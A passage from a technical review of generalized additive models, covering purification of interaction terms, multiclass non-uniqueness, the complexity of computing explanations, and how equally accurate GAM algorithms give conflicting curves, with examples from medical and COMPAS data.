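The totals are the same as before, but now each sign appears to raise the risk by itself. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that a model that adds a point if *either* sign is present gives the same two curves and the same heatmap with plus and minus swapped. After this step, "both are necessary" and "either is enough" differ only in the constant and in which heatmap cells are positive or negative, although they sound like different kinds of interaction.

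Lengerich and colleagues propose making the second kind of display standard. They define a pure interaction as the part of the outcome's variation that no function of fewer inputs can explain. This follows the *functional ANOVA*, a statistical method for splitting a function into a constant, single-input effects, pairwise effects and so on. In a heatmap, every row and column must average zero, with each cell weighted by how common its combination of inputs is.

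Their algorithm, called purification, subtracts each row's weighted average from the row and adds it to the curve for that input. It then does the same for the columns. Adjusting the columns can change the row averages, so it repeats both steps until all the row and column averages are zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. None of these steps changes the model's predictions. With equal weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough, and with other weights the first pass still moves almost everything. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same procedure to larger interactions, starting with those that involve the most inputs and working down.

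The result depends on the weights. Suppose that only 10% of patients in the example have low blood pressure, independently of their breathing. The average of x1·x2 among patients who breathe fast is then 0.1, so the breathing curve steps up by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The model and its predictions are the same, but the curve has changed because it now averages over a different population. A hospital that purified a purchased model on its own patients could get different curves from the vendor's.

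Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the inputs the correct choice of weights, but analysts seldom know it. They compared three estimates: equal weights for all cells, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care, the age curve hardly changed with the choice of weights. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was part of many interactions, changed considerably, including in its shape near a value of 50. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that courts use in bail decisions, and found that the size of the effects varied with the weights. Anyone auditing such a score for bias should therefore report the weights used.

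Even so, an unpurified heatmap can be much worse. In a housing model built from boosted trees, the heatmap for latitude and longitude showed California's most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification fixed the problem.

Some methods try to separate the single-input curves from the pairwise terms during training. *DNAMite* (2024), an additive model for survival times, trains the curves first, freezes them, and only then trains the pairwise terms. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) requires each curve to be uncorrelated with the pairwise terms that use the same input, and measures how far the trained model departs from this. Training in two stages reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the GA2M with the unstable curve for blood urea nitrogen was also trained this way.

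Purification does not fix concurvity either. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit construction of the unique decomposition for continuous inputs, provided that every combination of values within the allowed ranges occurs with at least some minimum density. Two identical inputs violate this condition because almost none of the possible combinations of their values occur. Strongly correlated inputs come close to violating it, and the curves then depend on very few cases.

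Other rules split the same predictions into different curves. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) analyses one that assigns to each input value the average prediction for the cases that share it. For the model 2x1 + 0x2, where both inputs average zero with equal spread and have a correlation of 0.9, the paper's formulas give x2 a line with a slope of 1.8, although the model ignores x2. They then add an "interaction" of −1.8·x2 to restore the predictions. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) shows that every rule in a family of such rules produces a unique decomposition, so uniqueness alone does not make a decomposition the right one.

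### More than two classes

A model of a yes-or-no outcome needs only one score, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With three or more classes, a GAM usually computes a separate score for each, so every input has one curve per class. The *softmax* formula converts the K scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = e^(Fk) / (e^(F1) + … + e^(FK))

The model computes each class's probability as a fraction. Adding the same function of age to every class's age curve multiplies every term in that fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows six versions of a model with one input and three classes. All the curves rise in one version, fall in another and oscillate in a third, but all six versions give identical predictions.

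As a result, a curve can rise while the probability of its class falls. In the following example, each class starts with a probability of one third, and then one input changes.

| Class | Rise in its curve | Probability afterwards | Rise after subtracting 2 from every curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 6.7% | −1.0 |
| B | +1.5 | 11.1% | −0.5 |
| C | +3.5 | 82.1% | +1.5 |

All three curves rise in the original version, even though A and B become much less likely. The version in the last column makes the same predictions, but its signs match the changes in probability.

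The 2019 paper proposes two axioms for choosing a version, monotonicity and smoothness. Monotonicity requires each class's curve to rise and fall with the average logarithm of that class's predicted probability among cases with the same input value. Smoothness requires the version with the least total squared change, so that a jump in a curve reflects a real jump in the predictions. The paper proves that a version satisfying monotonicity always exists and gives a formula for the smoothest such version. In the example above, the formula subtracts 2.

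The paper applied this to nearly four million births in the United States in 2011, with twelve classes: survival, ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. The usual display fixes the survival curve at zero and shows the rest relative to it. There, all eleven death curves fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. After the repair, the risk of death from congenital malformations peaked at about 1,500 grams, and the risk of a fatal accident was lower for the smallest babies. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns matched what they knew.

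The repair restores only part of what a yes-or-no model guarantees, because the first axiom concerns an average. Suppose class C is almost impossible for a particular patient, while A and B each have a probability of about 50%. The change in the table then raises this patient's probability of B to about 62%, even though the repaired curve for B falls.

### Facts about the model and facts about the data

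Non-uniqueness only slightly weakens the claim that a GAM's plots describe the model exactly. The curves of 5x1 − 3x2 are correct for that model, and purification doesn't change the score a GA2M gives any patient. But a conclusion drawn from one plot alone, such as "fast breathing has no effect by itself", is unreliable unless the reader knows which convention produced the plot. Non-uniqueness does much more to weaken the claim that the curves reveal the structure of the data, because x3 and x5 can replace each other with almost no loss of accuracy.

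Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. One version credits only inputs that the model uses, while the other also credits inputs correlated with them. In a test on a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average. Using the first version's rankings lowered the predicted odds of default far more. The second version did better at discovery. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements, then fitted a regression that tends to keep one input from each correlated group. The second version recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across correlated inputs.

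A concurvity penalty also tends to keep one input from each overlapping group, so by the same reasoning it suits a lender who has to explain a particular model better than a biologist looking for causes. Zhang, Martinelli and John similarly argue that a single reproducible set of curves may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need predictable behaviour, but is risky to rely on for understanding the data. For understanding the data, they favour showing experts several models that predict about equally well. This makes the ambiguity visible but gives the experts more plots to read.

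## How hard it is to compute explanations of an additive model

Once an analyst has chosen a set of curves, the plots and the constant determine every decision the model makes. A reader may still want to know things that no single plot shows, such as which facts about a patient were enough to trigger an alarm. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines whether a computer can answer such questions efficiently for a GAM. This depends on the question, how the model represents its curves, and which values the inputs can take.

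Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that one class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

### Questions about one decision

Suppose a hospital model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is at least 50%, which means a score of 0 or more. Its constant is −2.5, and each of its four inputs has three possible values. For one patient, the curves give the following heights:

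| Input | Patient's value | Height | Heights at the other values | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 75 or over | +3 | −1 (50 to 74), −2 (under 50) | 5 |
| Breathing rate | Fast | +2 | −1 (normal), −1 (slow) | 3 |
| Blood pressure | High | +1 | −3 (normal), +2 (low) | 4 |
| Temperature | High | 0 | −0.2 (normal), +0.2 (low) | 0.2 |

The score is −2.5 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.5, so the alarm goes off.

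A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. The smallest one for this patient's alarm is age and blood pressure. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of inputs that could flip the decision if they changed. Here age alone is enough, since the score would be −1.5 if the patient were under 50.

An input is *redundant* if changing it does not alter the decision for any patient. Temperature is redundant in this model even though its curve is not flat. The constant and the other three heights always add to a number ending in .5, so their sum is at least 0.5 away from zero, and temperature moves it by at most 0.2.

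One can also fix some inputs and compute the share of *completions* (combinations of values for the remaining inputs) that lead to the same decision. With only age fixed, the alarm goes off in 18 of the 27 completions.

*Shapley values*, which data scientists often view as SHAP plots, divide the gap between this patient's output and the average output among the inputs. To compute them, one reveals the patient's values one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. If the inputs are independent, revealing an input changes a GAM's expected score by the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height, whatever the order. (The paper's appendix also divides this by the number of inputs, which is a slip.) If the three values are equally common, each curve in the example averages zero, so the Shapley values for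 the score are the curves' heights at the patient's values.

For the decision itself, counted as 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, they are quite different:

| Input | Shapley value for the score | Shapley value for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +3 | 0.52 |
| Breathing rate | +2 | 0.02 |
| Blood pressure | +1 | 0.19 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |

Fast breathing adds twice as much to the score as high blood pressure does, but it has much less effect on whether the alarm goes off.

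### What counts as hard

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any of these checkable problems.

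The hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, which means that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems. Most computer scientists believe this, but it was still unproved in late November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-generated proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls a long-standing "warmup" to P ≠ NP.

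### Ranking the inputs

In a GAM, there is no need to test every set of inputs for sufficiency, which would be slow for a model with 30 inputs because it has over a billion sets. The last column of the first table gives the most that each input could lower the score, and by the difference property this amount does not depend on the other inputs. The worst case for a given set is therefore the patient's score minus the largest possible falls of all the inputs outside it.

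The method sorts the inputs by their possible fall and fixes them in that order until the worst case is still an alarm:

| Inputs fixed | Total fall of the others | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | −8.7 |
| Age | 7.2 | −3.7 |
| Age, blood pressure | 3.2 | +0.3 |

No smaller set can work, because fixing the inputs that could lower the score most minimizes how much the rest could lower it. To find the fewest inputs whose change can flip the decision, one goes down the same ranking, starting with age, until the combined changes could bring the score below zero. If the patient's score is negative, the method ranks inputs by how much they could raise the score instead.

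Barceló and colleagues gave this argument for linear models with yes-or-no inputs, and Bassan and colleagues extended it to curves. The only new step is finding each curve's lowest and highest points. If an input has a small fixed list of values, a program can try them all. For a cubic spline, the lowest point of each polynomial piece is either at one of its ends or where its slope is zero, and a formula gives the points of zero slope.

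Explanations are harder to compute for neural additive models. A whole number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 has n binary digits, so a single input can encode the answers to n yes-or-no questions. A deep network can extract these digits one after another and then evaluate a logical formula on them. Checking whether the network's curve ever rises above zero is then equivalent to checking whether any combination of answers makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Even with only one input, the curve can have exponentially many bends.

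Bassan and colleagues list EBMs as equally hard, but their proof of this has a gap. They build trees with tests such as x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 4, and treat each test as reading one binary digit of x. But 8 passes the test x ≥ 2 even though its binary form, 1000, has a 0 in the twos place. A sum of trees that all use the same single input is a step function with at most one more step than the trees have splits in total, so a program can list the height of every step and pick the lowest. The smallest sufficient reason and the smallest change should therefore be easy to find for EBMs on continuous inputs too.

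### Why counting is harder

A program can check that a set is sufficient by testing only the worst completion. To find the share of completions that keep the decision, it has to count those whose score stays above zero, and ranking the inputs doesn't give that count.

Barceló and colleagues proved that counting completions is hard even for linear models, using the knapsack problem. In the counting version of that problem, the task is to find how many selections from a list of weighted objects fit in a bag with a weight limit. A GAM can represent this if its starting score equals the bag's limit and each input has two values, one that leaves the score alone and one that lowers it by the weight of an object. A completion then keeps the score at zero or above exactly when the corresponding selection fits. A fast way to count such completions would therefore also count knapsack selections, which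 is a #P-hard problem.

Shapley values for the decision are hard to compute for a related reason. The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold, so the effect of revealing one input depends on how close the other inputs have brought the score to that threshold. Computing the values exactly is at least as hard as counting the cases that trigger the alarm.

Rounding the heights can make counting easy. Suppose a GAM has 30 inputs with ten values each, and every height is a multiple of 0.1 between −5 and 5. There are 10³⁰ combinations of values but only 3,001 possible totals. A program can process the inputs one at a time, tracking how many combinations give each total, which takes about 900,000 additions. Bassan and colleagues recommend this kind of rounding when each input has a short list of values. Barceló and colleagues showed that, for linear models, a program can efficiently approximate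 the count to any chosen relative accuracy.

### The overall pattern

The main results of Bassan and colleagues are as follows, where "easy" means solvable in polynomial time:

| Question | Any GAM, short list of values per input | Splines, continuous inputs | NAMs, continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
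| Whether an input is redundant | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Share of completions | Hard unless rounded | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values for a numerical prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for a decision | Hard unless rounded | Hard | Hard |

Whether a feature is redundant is the only question that continuous inputs make easier to answer. If the inputs of a spline GAM vary continuously and the decision is not the same for everyone, the other curves can bring the score arbitrarily close to the threshold, so any curve that is not flat will sometimes change the decision. When inputs take only a few values, there may be no score near the threshold, as in the hospital example, and finding out whether any combination of values produces one can require a long search.

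Additive structure makes some explanations much easier to compute. For an unrestricted neural network, it is hard to check whether a given set of inputs is sufficient, meaning that fixing those inputs determines the output, and harder still to find the smallest such set. Both tasks are easy for a NAM if each input has a short list of possible values. Whether an additive model is easier to explain than other transparent models depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a linear model but NP-hard to find for a decision tree. They also found that counting the ways to fill in missing inputs that give a positive output is easy for a tree and hard for a linear model.

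*Additive Models Explained* leaves pairwise terms to later work. Such terms would undermine the ranking method, because how much an input can lower the score would depend on the values of the inputs it is paired with. Finding the lowest possible total of many pairwise terms is NP-hard even if every input has only two values, because maximum cut, a standard NP-hard problem about dividing a network in two, is a special case.

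### Neural additive models in practice

Explanations that are hard to compute in the worst case can still be manageable for typical models. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) computed smallest sufficient reasons for NAMs trained on three standard datasets, one on breast cancer and two on credit. They let each free input vary only within a limited distance of its actual value. Their method uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays above a given level. It narrows down each curve's lowest point until the inputs can be ranked, then searches the ranking for the smallest sufficient set. The average time per explanation was between 36 and 318 seconds, and the sets contained four to six inputs.

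They also tried evaluating 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve instead of using the verifier. This took only five to seven seconds, but just 31% and 25% of the resulting sets on the two credit datasets were sufficient, because the sampled points missed narrow dips in the curves.

Software usually draws NAM plots by evaluating the network at sampled points. The plots are exact only at those points, although Agarwal and colleagues called them an exact description of the model. A dip too narrow to appear in the plot can still change a decision.

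EBMs avoid this problem. An EBM divides each continuous input into bins and looks up each input's contribution in a table, according to *EBM Internals*, a guide to InterpretML, the standard software for fitting EBMs. By default, InterpretML allows at most 1,024 bins per input, so a program can find the exact lowest point of every curve in a ten-input EBM by scanning at most 10,240 numbers.

### Computers and readers

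None of these papers tested people. Barceló and colleagues point out that most definitions of interpretability refer to humans, and they do not claim that their own is definitive. They also list the focus on worst cases as a limitation.

The worst case probably matters little for a small GAM, though this is an inference from the sizes involved, not a published finding. Ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets, and a program can test them all almost instantly once it knows the lowest points. If counting completions exactly would take too long, the program can estimate the share to within about one percentage point from 10,000 random completions.

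Questions that are easy for a computer can still be difficult for a reader. In the hospital example, a reader looking at the patient's contributions would probably pick age and fast breathing as the reasons for the alarm, because they add the most to the score. But those two are not sufficient, because with normal blood pressure and temperature the score would be −0.7 and the alarm would not go off. To find the right pair, the reader must find the lowest point of every curve, which may be far from the patient's value, then subtract, sort and add. Few people would do this by hand for thirty plots.

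The guarantee also covers combinations of input values that may never occur. If the inputs are strongly correlated, a smaller set of inputs may determine the decision for every realistic patient, but the plots do not show which combinations are realistic.

A GAM can therefore be fully transparent in structure even if readers can't answer every question about its decisions from its plots. Software can compute many of the missing answers exactly, but readers then depend on that computation as well as on the plots.

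## Equally accurate additive models that disagree

Many sets of curves can fit the same data, but an analyst usually runs one algorithm and looks at one set. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted GAMs to the same datasets with nine algorithms and compared both the curves and the predictions to see how much depends on the choice of algorithm.

Four of the algorithms build their curves from boosted trees. The standard EBM cycles through the inputs, fitting each new tree to the remaining error using one input at a time. EBM-BF, a "best-first" version, instead builds each new tree on whichever input reduces the error most. XGB uses the boosting package XGBoost with single-split trees, which cannot learn interactions. XGB-L2 does the same but restricts each tree to one randomly chosen input. Two other algorithms are cubic splines and the fused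 lasso additive model (FLAM), which gives each distinct value of an input its own height and penalises differences between neighbouring heights. The last three are forms of logistic regression and served as baselines.

The ten datasets concern yes-or-no outcomes such as death in hospital, card fraud and reoffending, and have between 457 and 284,807 cases and between 6 and 57 inputs. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Average AUC across the datasets was 86.6% for EBM and XGB, 86.5% for splines and 86.4% for FLAM. XGBoost with deeper trees, which can learn interactions, also averaged 86.6%. An analyst therefore has almost no reason to prefer one of these four GAMs to another on accuracy.

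### Opposite answers about race

The COMPAS dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict from six inputs who will reoffend. The AUC was 74.5% for EBM-BF, 74.3% for splines and 74.2% for FLAM, and each figure varied by at least 1.5 points between runs.

Someone checking these models for racial bias would find almost no effect of race in the EBM-BF model and a strong one in the spline model. FLAM also shows a strong effect of race, but its curve for length of stay is flat, while the spline model's climbs steeply. Chang and colleagues regard that climb as overconfident extrapolation from few cases.

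The other inputs carry some of the same information as race, so EBM-BF can predict well while barely using race. Its predictions can therefore differ greatly between racial groups even if its race curve is flat.

### Models that rely on few inputs

Chang and colleagues measured how widely a model spreads its predictions over the inputs. They started with each model's constant and added back its curves one at a time, choosing the one that reduced the error most at each step. They then plotted the remaining error, rescaled to run from 100 with no curves to 0 with all of them. The average height of this graph is the model's *feature density*. It is near 0 if one or two inputs account for almost all of the error reduction and near 50 if every input contributes equally. Feature density averaged 20.4 for EBM and 16.2 for EBM-BF.

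A model with low density uses few inputs, which makes it simpler to read, but Chang and colleagues see two dangers in this. The model can be biased through an input such as a postcode even when its curve for race is flat. It may also omit an input that matters only to a small group, such as a rare disease, because that input hardly affects the total error.

They tested the second danger by computing each model's loss, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities, separately for each group. The following figures are increases in loss over the standard EBM.

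| Data and group | People | EBM-BF | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| Income, American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Income, "Other" | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |

The last column is the cleaner test because only one input changes. Removing race hardly mattered overall but made predictions noticeably worse for some small groups. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because a few individuals can easily shift an average over 31 people, let alone 11, and the paper gives no margins of error for the groups. When Chang and colleagues removed sex instead of race, the loss for the 11 Native American defendants fell by 5.3%. The results support the concern that overall accuracy can hide poor predictions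 for rare groups, but they are too noisy to show how common the problem is.

### Testing curves against a known truth

The true curves behind real data are unknown, so Chang and colleagues created datasets whose true curves were known. They trained a GAM on each of six real datasets, then kept the inputs and replaced the outcomes with the model's predictions. That GAM's curves were then the true curves, which the other algorithms had to recover. They did this with five kinds of GAM, which gave thirty datasets.

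For each dataset they measured the average distance between the learned and true curves, then rescaled it so that the worst algorithm scored 0 and the best 100. Each algorithm tended to do well when its own kind had produced the truth. To avoid rewarding a lucky match, they kept only each algorithm's lowest score over the five sources:

| Algorithm | Average AUC on real data | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
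|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 86.4% | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| XGB | 86.6% | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 86.6% | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 86.5% | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| EBM-BF | 86.2% | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3% | 19.4 | 20.3 |

The four GAMs that were almost tied on accuracy differ widely in the last column. A more indirect test on real data gave a similar order. Chang and colleagues trained each algorithm on several random halves of the training data and averaged its predictions, which leaves mostly systematic errors. XGB had the smallest systematic error and FLAM the next smallest, but their predictions varied more from sample to sample than those of EBM or splines.

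Accuracy indicated fidelity least reliably for splines, especially when the true curves had jumps. Chang and colleagues note that most published research using GAMs to find patterns relied on only one algorithm, typically splines, and ask whether another would have led to different conclusions.

They recommend tree-based GAMs. Their summary ranks five algorithms on six properties and adds up the ranks, so a lower total is better. EBM gets 12.5, XGB 13, FLAM 17, splines 22 and logistic regression 25.5. This order depends partly on which properties they chose. One is feature density, with more counted as better. Without it, XGB leads with 9, and EBM (11.5) is barely ahead of FLAM (12). They also left out the small datasets common in research on splines, where a preference for smooth curves might make up for the lack of data.

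The authors also have a stake in the result. Caruana helped develop the EBM, Tan had worked with him on using tree-based GAMs to audit black boxes, and the study grew out of an internship at Microsoft Research, where Caruana works. These ties do not invalidate the measurements, several of which favour FLAM over EBM, but they are a reason to give the measurements more weight than the overall ranking.

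### Smoothing, a choice the reader does not see

Much of the disagreement comes from how each algorithm treats bends and jumps. The wiggliness penalty that spline programs add to the prediction error is

λ · Σj ∫ fj″(x)² dx

where fj″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve for input j bends. A common version, the P-spline penalty, replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points called knots:

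Σk (θk+2 − 2θk+1 + θk)²

Here θk is roughly the curve's height at knot k. Each term is zero if three neighbouring heights lie on a straight line.

Other algorithms penalise different things. FLAM adds up how far the curve rises and falls in total, and some GAMs with stepped curves count the steps. The three penalties judge the same shapes quite differently:

| Heights at five knots | Squared bends | Total rise and fall | Number of steps |
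|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Jump: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spike: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Zigzag: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The spline penalty does not penalize ramps but penalizes jumps heavily, and tripling a jump's height multiplies its penalty by nine. Splines therefore tend to turn a jump into a slope. FLAM applies the same penalty to a jump as to a ramp of equal height, so it can keep a large jump, but it flattens weak effects because it penalizes even small rises. A penalty on the number of steps favours a few large steps.

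Each of these penalties has a weight like λ. A very high weight turns a spline into a straight line and a FLAM curve into a horizontal one, while a very low weight lets either fit noise in the sample. Tree-based GAMs usually have no such penalty, so their roughness depends on settings such as the number of trees and how many resampled models the program averages. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) points out that λ and the number of spline pieces directly affect how interpretable the result is.

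Software normally picks λ to predict new cases well overall. A jump that affects few people has little influence on that choice, even if it is the most important part of the plot for them. The plot does not show λ or how the curve would look with another value.

A high λ can hide real jumps. In the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, one input measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff often did not measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. EBM and FLAM both show a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline cannot drop that fast, so its curve is distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimates the risk for patients in that range.

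Jagged curves carry the opposite risk, of showing features that are not real. On the same records, EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are thresholds at which doctors start more aggressive treatment, and note that splines and FLAM miss them. But in their simulation with a smooth true curve, EBM and XGB also drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The dips in the real data may well reflect treatment, but the plot alone cannot establish this.

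Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) describe the same dilemma in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, which compares five additive models on twelve datasets. For predicting income, splines, EBM and GAMI-Net (a neural GAM with pairwise terms) had similar F1 scores of 0.854, 0.866 and 0.856, where 1 is perfect. Their curves for age broadly agreed, though EBM's had more small peaks. But their curves for capital gains had different shapes. EBM also spread importance over several inputs, while GAMI-Net relied mostly on one. The neural additive model overfitted badly at its default settings and produced curves too jagged to read.

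Zschech and colleagues suggest that future software could let users choose between smooth and jagged curves. That would at least make the choice visible, but a user's preference for smooth curves is not evidence that the true relationship is smooth.

### Looking at all the good models

An analyst can study every model that is nearly as good as the best, a collection called the *Rashomon set*, instead of choosing one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for approximating this set for GAMs whose curves are step functions with few steps.

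Suppose that the positions of the steps are fixed. A model is then just a list of heights, ω, and the set contains every list whose loss L(ω), including penalties, is at most some limit θ. In most of their experiments θ is 1% above the lowest possible loss, L*. Near the best model ω*, the loss is approximately

L(ω) ≈ L* + ½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*)

where the matrix H records how quickly the loss rises in each direction. Setting this to at most θ gives an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension per height. It is long in directions where the heights can change a lot at little cost, such as raising one curve while lowering another that overlaps with it.

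Starting from this approximation, the method enlarges the ellipsoid as far as it can while penalising any sampled model whose true loss exceeds θ. To explore models with fewer steps, it forces neighbouring steps to have equal heights. This cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and the slice is also an ellipsoid. Computing a slice took less than a millisecond, while fitting a new ellipsoid took between 300 and 1,100 seconds.

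A user can use the ellipsoid to find the lowest and highest importance that an input has in any good model. In diabetes data, blood glucose was important even in the good model that relied on it least. A user can also ask for a curve that only falls, or redraw a curve by hand, and get the closest model that still predicts well. When Zhong and colleagues tried to remove a jump at a blood pressure of about 60, the curve they requested was outside the set of good models, and the closest acceptable one kept a small jump. Editing the GAM directly would not have shown them that the requested curve was outside the set.

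Researchers can also use the method to check whether a striking feature is common to the good models. In MIMIC-II, Zhong and colleagues saw a deep dip in the oxygen curve at about 330. They sampled 10,000 models from the ellipsoid, and in 7,012 of them the curve jumped downward at that point. To their surprise, it jumped upward in some of the others. Only about 0.012% of the cases were in that interval, so even a huge change in the curve's height there hardly affected the loss.

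This dip may not be the drop at 332 that Chang and colleagues traced to filled-in averages. Filling in averages should put many patients at that value, but this dip involves only a tiny fraction of them, so the two papers may have prepared the data differently or found different features. The figure of 7,012 out of 10,000 is the share of sampled models that have the dip, not a 70% chance that the dip is real, and it depends on how one defines and samples the set.

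Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a person could comprehend so many possible arrangements of steps, and they suggest an interactive display. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes another option, profiles that average an input's effects across many near-optimal models. An averaged curve is easier to read than 10,000 separate ones, but it could be nearly flat where some models' curves jump up and others jump down.

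### What newer benchmarks add

Recent benchmarks mostly confirm that GAMs predict well. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with simpler models and black boxes on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They assessed the plots themselves, by inspection.

In the larger benchmark by Billa and colleagues, EBM stayed among the best methods for numerical outcomes even when the test cases came from a quarter of the outcome range that was missing from training. An earlier study had found that another GAM could beat EBM, and Billa and colleagues attribute the different result to that study's ban on pairwise terms in EBM. Some of EBM's lead may therefore come from these terms, which are shown as heatmaps and make its single-input curves less complete as explanations.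 Billa and colleagues measured interpretability only by counting coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, so their rankings don't show whether a GAM's curves are right.

Tests with known curves are rarer and use simple examples. Ferrere and colleagues found that EBM and a neural additive model both closely followed the true curves for two inputs and gave almost no effect to a third. *neuralGAM* (2025) compared the software package it presents with another package for neural GAMs. Both recovered the overall shape of three known curves, though the other package deviated more on two of them. So different algorithms can agree on the true curves when the problem is easy, but these tests do not cover the overlapping inputs and ranges with little data found in hospital records.

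Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, studied what happens where there are no training data. They built a spline model with a curve for each input and a heatmap for every pair of inputs. On a collection of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for both two-class and multi-class problems. In each of 40 datasets, they then used a search algorithm to find a connected region that was hard to predict from the remaining data. They removed that region, trained on the rest and tested on the removed region.

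They compared their model with LightGBM, a black box made of boosted trees, using R², the share of variation that a model explains. R² is negative if the model does worse than always guessing the average. They excluded datasets on which the comparison seemed uninformative, which left 22. Both models usually did worse in the missing region, but the spline model's R² fell by 0.25 less on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.49), and it fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets.

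A single dataset, on laptop prices, accounts for much of the average advantage. LightGBM's R² there was −2.36 and the spline model's was −0.01. The paper's rule was to exclude datasets on which both models scored below zero, so this one should have been excluded. Without it, the average falls to 0.16.

The same rule removed the spline model's worst failures. On two datasets about computer activity, the spline model explained about 98% of the variation in ordinary tests, but its R² in the missing region was −111 on one and −232 on the other. LightGBM also failed there, but its R² values were between −5 and −6. The spline model may usually extrapolate better, but its failures can be much worse.

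Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smoothness of splines. But they set the weight of their roughness penalty to zero, so any smoothness came from the form of the splines and other parts of the training. They also did not test a tree-based GAM, which would have helped separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of adding up small functions.

Some curves and heatmaps had pronounced bends in places with no training cases. In a model of concrete strength, this happened on the curve for superplasticizer, an additive that makes wet concrete flow more easily. The model explained 93% of the variation in ordinary tests, but such tests contain few or no cases in those places, so they cannot check the curve there. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew a histogram of the training data behind each curve and a dot for each case on the heatmaps, so readers can see where the training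 data lie.

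## How terms and bends add to a reader's effort

Papers on GAMs usually assume that anyone who has seen the plot of a one-input function understands that function. In an appendix to *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) write that many papers make this assumption tacitly while introducing algorithms that sometimes produce very complicated curves, and that the assumption is too strong in certain scenarios. They rely on it themselves in their rules for building transparent models out of curves and arithmetic.

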